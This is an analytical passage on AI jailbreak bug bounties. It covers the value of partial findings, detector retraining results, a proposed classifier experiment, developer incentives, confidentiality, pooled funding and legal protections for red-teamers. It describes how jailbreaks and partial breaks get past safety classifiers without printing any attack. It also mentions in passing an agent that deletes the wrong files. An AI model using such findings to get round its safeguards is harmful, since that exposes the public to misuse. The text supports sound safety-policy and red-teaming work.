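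Outsiders add much less when they report small changes to known jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, retraining a jailbreak detector every week on its own labels reduced missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false positives held at 0.1%. This worked as well as having people label all the earlier data. A second method extracted the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, tried it on other harmful questions and checked the answers. It missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some new kinds that the retrained detector had missed. The jailbreaks were from 2023 and simpler than those in current bounties, but the retraining result is a reason to pay little or nothing for near-duplicates.

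### Partial findings compared with complete breaks

No published study appears to compare training on partial findings with training on complete breaks. One reason may be that researchers often discard unsuccessful attacks before training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) kept only cases where the model refused a plain harmful request but answered the jailbroken version, which left 830 to 1,330 examples. Google also built its training set from successful attacks. Both sets excluded near misses, so neither study can show what effect including them would have had.

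The closest result comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which tests a defence that adjusts selected parts of a model's internal processing. The paper compares a version trained on harmful requests with no jailbreak attached and another trained on a mixture of those requests, human-written jailbreaks and automated attacks. The first rejected 96.44% of attacks and the second 96.58%. A version trained only on human-written jailbreaks did slightly better, at 98.32%, but refused slightly more harmless requests (11.12%, against about 10% for the other two). If real jailbreaks add so little to training, the difference between partial and complete ones may hardly matter. But the tests used fixed attacks, and many defences look good against those.

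A direct experiment could use the development history of each complete break. Anthropic may already have records of early versions that worked on only a few questions, because its later campaigns required participants to document how they developed their attacks.

1. Choose techniques for which there is both a complete break and an earlier, partial version by the same researcher.
2. Train four classifiers by the same recipe. Give one no reports, one the early versions, one the finished versions and one an equal mixture. Use the same number of reports, generated variants and harmless examples in the last three.
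3. Set the thresholds so that all four refuse the same share of ordinary traffic.
4. Test them on the finished attacks with new questions, on variants of those attacks, and on techniques that researchers first reported after the training data was complete.
5. Assign new red-teamers to the four classifiers at random, without telling them which one they are attacking.

If the classifier trained on early versions of the attacks blocked the finished versions almost as well as the one trained on the finished versions, buying the partial findings early could have prevented the complete breaks. If none of the three classifiers trained on reports did better than the fourth classifier on later techniques, training on reports would help only against variants of the reported attacks. The experiment leaves out partial findings that never became finished attacks, which may be most of them. Estimating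 the value of a typical partial finding would require a fifth classifier trained on those.

The red-teaming step would take a lot of work if the developer counted only high-risk findings. Suppose one classifier has the exchange classifier's rate of 0.00885 high-risk findings per thousand queries and another has half that rate. The developer would need about four million queries against each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. At the pace of Anthropic's production test, those queries would take about 70,000 hours in total. Counting every question that a red-teamer gets answered would produce many more data points from the same effort, so the experiment would need to record partial findings even if the developer did not pay for them.

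## What developers gain and where their interests diverge from safety

The fourth premise in the case for paying is that the gain outweighs the triage work, false positives and misuse. This probably holds for testing alone. Anthropic paid about $92,000 for jailbreak reports in its first campaign and got an estimated 4,720 hours of work. Contractors at an assumed $100 an hour would have charged $472,000 for the same time. Even if Anthropic's staff had spent three hours on each of the 113 reports at the same rate, the total would have been about $126,000, excluding model credits and the work of designing the programme.

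False positives can cost far more than triage. If a developer trains a classifier on partial findings and the new version wrongly blocks an extra 0.01% of ten million conversations a day, that is 1,000 more blocked conversations a day. If each block wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the loss is $365,000 a year, nearly four times what Anthropic spent on the whole campaign. The case for buying and studying partial findings is therefore stronger than the case for training on all of them.

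False positives mostly harm users, and a successful attack would mostly harm the public, so a finding can be worth much more to the public than to the developer. Suppose buying and fixing one partial finding costs $10,000 and removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that would cost the public $1 billion and the developer $50 million. The fix is worth $100,000 to the public but only $5,000 to the developer, so the developer would save money by doing nothing.

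### What a bounty gives the developer

Bounties give developers cheap testing and training data, and Anthropic also wants its standing programme to test whether its monitoring detects attacks. Partial findings are useful for this because they usually come with many failed attempts. The developer knows who made the attempts and when, so it can check whether its monitoring caught them.

A bounty can also give a developer early warning of weaknesses in its defences. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited attacks on classifiers the company had not yet released. Anthropic expected the results to help it prepare the stricter protections it thought future models might need.

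Developers then use the results as evidence for their safety claims. When the US government acted against Fable 5, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that government bodies, private organisations and its own teams had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

Having a bounty can also improve a developer's reputation. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published a comparison of seven developers that included whether each had a bounty for universal jailbreaks, and only Anthropic did. The comparison listed the programme's top reward and dates, but not how many reports the company had paid for. A developer could therefore get the same credit for a programme that rarely paid anyone.

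Finally, a bounty gives people a lawful way to report what they find. OpenAI's 2024 security bounty rules explicitly authorised testing that followed its policy. Many people already post jailbreaks on social media for fun, and some might go to the developer first if they knew it would welcome the report.

### Who decides what a finding is worth

OpenAI and Anthropic both judge the findings they pay for. This lets them reject reports that game the rubric, but a developer that grades a borderline finding low also saves money and has one less weakness to acknowledge.

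The Effective Altruism Forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* raises the possibility that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. The post's figures, six awards in total and an average of $250 over the latest three months, are for the public Safety Bug Bounty, so they don't show how OpenAI pays for partial jailbreaks in its private biology programme.

The figures are plausible, but the post dates the programme to July 2025, whereas OpenAI announced it on 25 March 2026. Within days of the announcement, DIGIT reported two awards averaging $500. Since the minimum is $250, an average of $250 means that every award in the latest three months was $250, so the two earlier awards must fall outside that period. If the other four awards were all $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total.

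OpenAI's ordinary security bounty is much larger. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports 409 rewarded flaws since April 2023, and DIGIT reports a recent average payout of $590.95.

Low payouts don't prove that the programme is unfair. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, and also suggests that too few people know about the programme. Six awards would be generous if OpenAI had received seven valid reports, but not if it had received 600, and it hasn't published the number of reports. Without describing any attack, a developer could settle the question by publishing how many reports it received, accepted and rejected, its reasons, and the range of payments.

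An outside adjudicator would be a stronger check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed that an independent expert hear appeals over severity grades, and the same expert could hear disputes about pay. The expert would need clearance to see harmful output, and a developer that chose and paid the expert could still influence the decisions. The expert would also need a standard to apply. They could decide whether an answer met half the rubric's benchmark, but not whether OpenAI had broken a promise that smaller awards "may be granted". Neither company mentions outside appeals in its public bounty terms.

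### Confidentiality

The threat of public complaints gives companies that run ordinary bug bounties a reason to treat researchers fairly, but jailbreak researchers often can't complain publicly. Participants in Anthropic's programme may disclose that it exists and that they take part, but little else. They need permission to reveal the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has resolved. OpenAI's ongoing programme still requires a non-disclosure agreement.

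Developers can easily justify secrecy while an attack still works. Even a partial finding helps other attackers, because someone who learns of a technique that answers four questions can concentrate on the other four. Calling an attack "resolved" can also be misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that some known techniques still got past Anthropic's deployed classifier, and a technique that one company has blocked may work on another company's model.

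But that is also why other developers need to know about it. Under Anthropic's public terms, a participant who found that a technique also worked on a competitor's model would apparently need Anthropic's consent to report it there. Scientists lose out too, because they can't study how often partial findings turn into complete breaks. Anthropic has published results from its campaigns, and Zhu and colleagues tested jailbreaks from its bounty reports, but the developer chooses what to release and has a reason to prefer results that make its safeguards look good.

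Anthropic is more open about ordinary security flaws. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic's policy, under which the company supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. Jailbreaks may deserve a longer delay because developers often can't fix them completely, but that doesn't require permanent silence about every resolved case. A researcher could describe a technique in general terms, report how many questions it got the model to answer and how long the developer took to respond, and leave out the working prompts.

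Confidentiality can also lower a finding's official severity. On the scale Anthropic drafted for cyber jailbreaks, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret can score 0 for discoverability. The lower score makes sense if secrecy keeps the technique from attackers. But the scale also lets a developer improve a grade by having the reporter sign a confidentiality agreement instead of fixing the weakness, and someone else may find the same technique.

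### Sharing reports and costs

Developers could share findings with one another without making them public. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard flaw reports and shared infrastructure for sending them to everyone affected. The proposal hasn't become normal practice. A later survey by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that researchers still face separate reporting channels with different rules.

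Sharing reports among developers would make more partial findings worth buying. Suppose a technique works on four developers' models, knowing about it is worth $3,000 to each developer, and the award and checking cost $6,000 in total. No single developer would buy the report, although it is worth $12,000 to the four together. With a pooled fund, each could contribute $1,500 and gain $1,500 overall.

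A pooled fund would also give developers less incentive to grade findings low, because a low grade would save the affected developer only part of the award. But the developer with the weakest safeguards would probably use the fund most, and the others might resent subsidising it. Charging each developer partly by the number of valid findings against its models would reduce that problem, though it would bring back some of the incentive to dispute findings. Competitors may also be reluctant to show one another their weaknesses. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions a pooled fund in its public bounty terms.

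### Rights over submitted data

Participants lack the right to publish what they submit, but Anthropic may use, store, share or publish any of it indefinitely for safety research, model development and related purposes, "without further obligation to Participant".

Developers have practical reasons to want broad rights to the reports they receive. A developer can't easily remove one person's examples from a trained classifier, and it may want to reuse old reports whenever it retrains. Asking for permission each time would be slow, and a researcher who had lost interest might never answer.

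However, nothing in the terms limits "model development" to safeguards. A chemist's report might correct a model's mistakes, and the developer could use those corrections to make the model better at chemistry.

The terms also don't make these rights depend on payment, so Anthropic can refuse to reward a technique that gets two answers with little detail and still train on it. This weakens the developer's incentive to pay for borderline findings. A small fixed fee for any unpaid report that the developer later uses in training or testing would help, but researchers would have to trust the developer to admit the use.

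### Narrow tests and broad claims

The private programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI focus on biology and use a fixed set of questions. The focus on biology makes sense because biological weapons could do exceptional harm. A fixed set lets the developer compare models over time, and fewer people have to see the dangerous questions.

A small set of questions can easily miss a real weakness. If a technique works on 5% of the dangerous questions in a field, five questions chosen at random will include none of that 5% about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and ten questions will include none 60% of the time. Such a set also doesn't test for cyberattacks, or for an agent that deletes the wrong files when nobody is attacking it.

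In its statement on Fable 5, Anthropic added that narrower jailbreaks affect every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Companies advertising a product and journalists summarising the result can easily leave out such qualifications.

Publishing partial findings would make safety claims more informative. The claim "no universal jailbreaks" is true whether the best attack got answers to one of eight questions or to seven of them. A developer could report the best score along with the number of active testers, the hours they worked and the share of ordinary traffic that the safeguards refused. Anthropic published most of this for its first campaign, but OpenAI's bounty announcements contain no comparable results.

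The Effective Altruism Forum post also says that bounty programmes may make a negligible difference, and calls for developers to study whether theirs help. A developer that had advertised its bounty as evidence of safety would have little reason to publish a disappointing result.

### How outside reaction affects reporting

A developer also has to consider what governments, customers and the press will do with a finding. The report behind the Fable 5 export controls described a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but it is right that such jailbreaks are hard to eliminate.

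A developer may prefer not to invite minor reports if they can lead to a heavy penalty. Suppose a bounty produces 20 minor findings a year, each worth $10,000 to the developer. If every report adds a 0.1% chance of a suspension that costs $50 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year, five times the $200,000 the findings are worth.

But a developer can't avoid outside findings by closing its bounty. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 technique without one. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and its chief executive also discussed the issue with US officials. A developer worried about sanctions may therefore keep its bounty but make it private and confidential. It would then still hear about weaknesses, with less risk that others would, but this protects the developer more than the public.

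Anthropic remained at least partly open to outside testing after the episode. It opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, without rewards, and drafted its severity scale partly so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. Quartz reports that the company also promised designated government partners more early access to future models.

The opposite problem is that a developer may not act on a report. Fixing a weakness takes staff time and may annoy customers with more false positives. If no regulator, customer or researcher will learn of the finding, the developer can accept the report and leave the model unchanged.

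Regulators could reduce both problems by basing their response on how severe the weakness is and how the developer handles it. They would penalise a developer that concealed a severe jailbreak, but not one that reported a minor jailbreak and fixed it within an agreed time. This requires severity grades that regulators trust, so it would be hard to operate if developers alone assigned them.

### Legal protection for researchers

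People accepted into a bounty programme have permission to attack the model, but someone who finds a partial jailbreak outside one may not. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that companies' usage policies generally prohibit inputs meant to draw out undesirable output, and that breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service. A researcher can therefore violate those terms just by testing whether a safeguard works.

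*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes two voluntary commitments. A company would promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. The protection would apply even if their findings exposed the company to criticism.

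Account suspension matters especially for partial findings. A researcher with a complete break might risk an account for $35,000, but few would do so for a discretionary award that could be nothing. Developers can reply that an attacker caught by monitoring could also claim to be doing research. Conditions on researchers help settle such cases afterwards, but developers can't use them to decide whom to block during an attack. Restoring the accounts of people who later prove good faith would be a reasonable compromise.

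*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a blog post about the proposal, credits an early draft of it with persuading OpenAI to extend its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting a safe harbour and pointing out that AI safety researchers lack protections that people who study ordinary software security have.

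One of those protections comes from the US Department of Justice, which announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a toxin, for instance, may not count as security research.

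HackerOne (2026) launched its own framework in January to fill the gap. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim against them. The framework is voluntary, and HackerOne earns money from the testing it encourages. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research, and neither company answered its request for comment.

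### Legal duties on outside testing

The European Union's most detailed rules on outside testing are in a code of practice for the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the Act. The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such developers.

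Under the code, signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable, or they search early and can't find anyone suitable. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code lists bug bounties as one possible way to monitor a released model but doesn't require them, and it sets no payment for partial findings.

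The protections for these evaluators go further than the bounty terms. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules such as avoiding significant risks to public safety. A company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, except in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. It also can't train its models on the evaluators' test runs without their express permission.

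It isn't clear how much these protections help participants in a private bounty. They cover independent external evaluators chosen under published criteria, and a company could argue that bounty participants are a separate group. If participants are covered, Anthropic's indefinite ban on disclosing resolved jailbreaks seems to conflict with the normal 30-day limit, although Anthropic could invoke the exception for dangerous findings. Anthropic's data terms would probably give it the permission it needs for training.

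The code also addresses the fear of reporting by recognising that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company may have to review its safety framework after a serious incident or a near miss (in the code, a broader term than "failed jailbreak"). But it has to restrict or withdraw a model only if that is necessary to keep the model's risks acceptable, so a minor jailbreak alone shouldn't lead to a restriction or withdrawal.

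California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, but it doesn't require them to run a bounty or accept jailbreak reports from the public. Its whistleblower protections cover only certain employees, so an outside researcher who believes a developer has hidden a serious finding can't rely on them.
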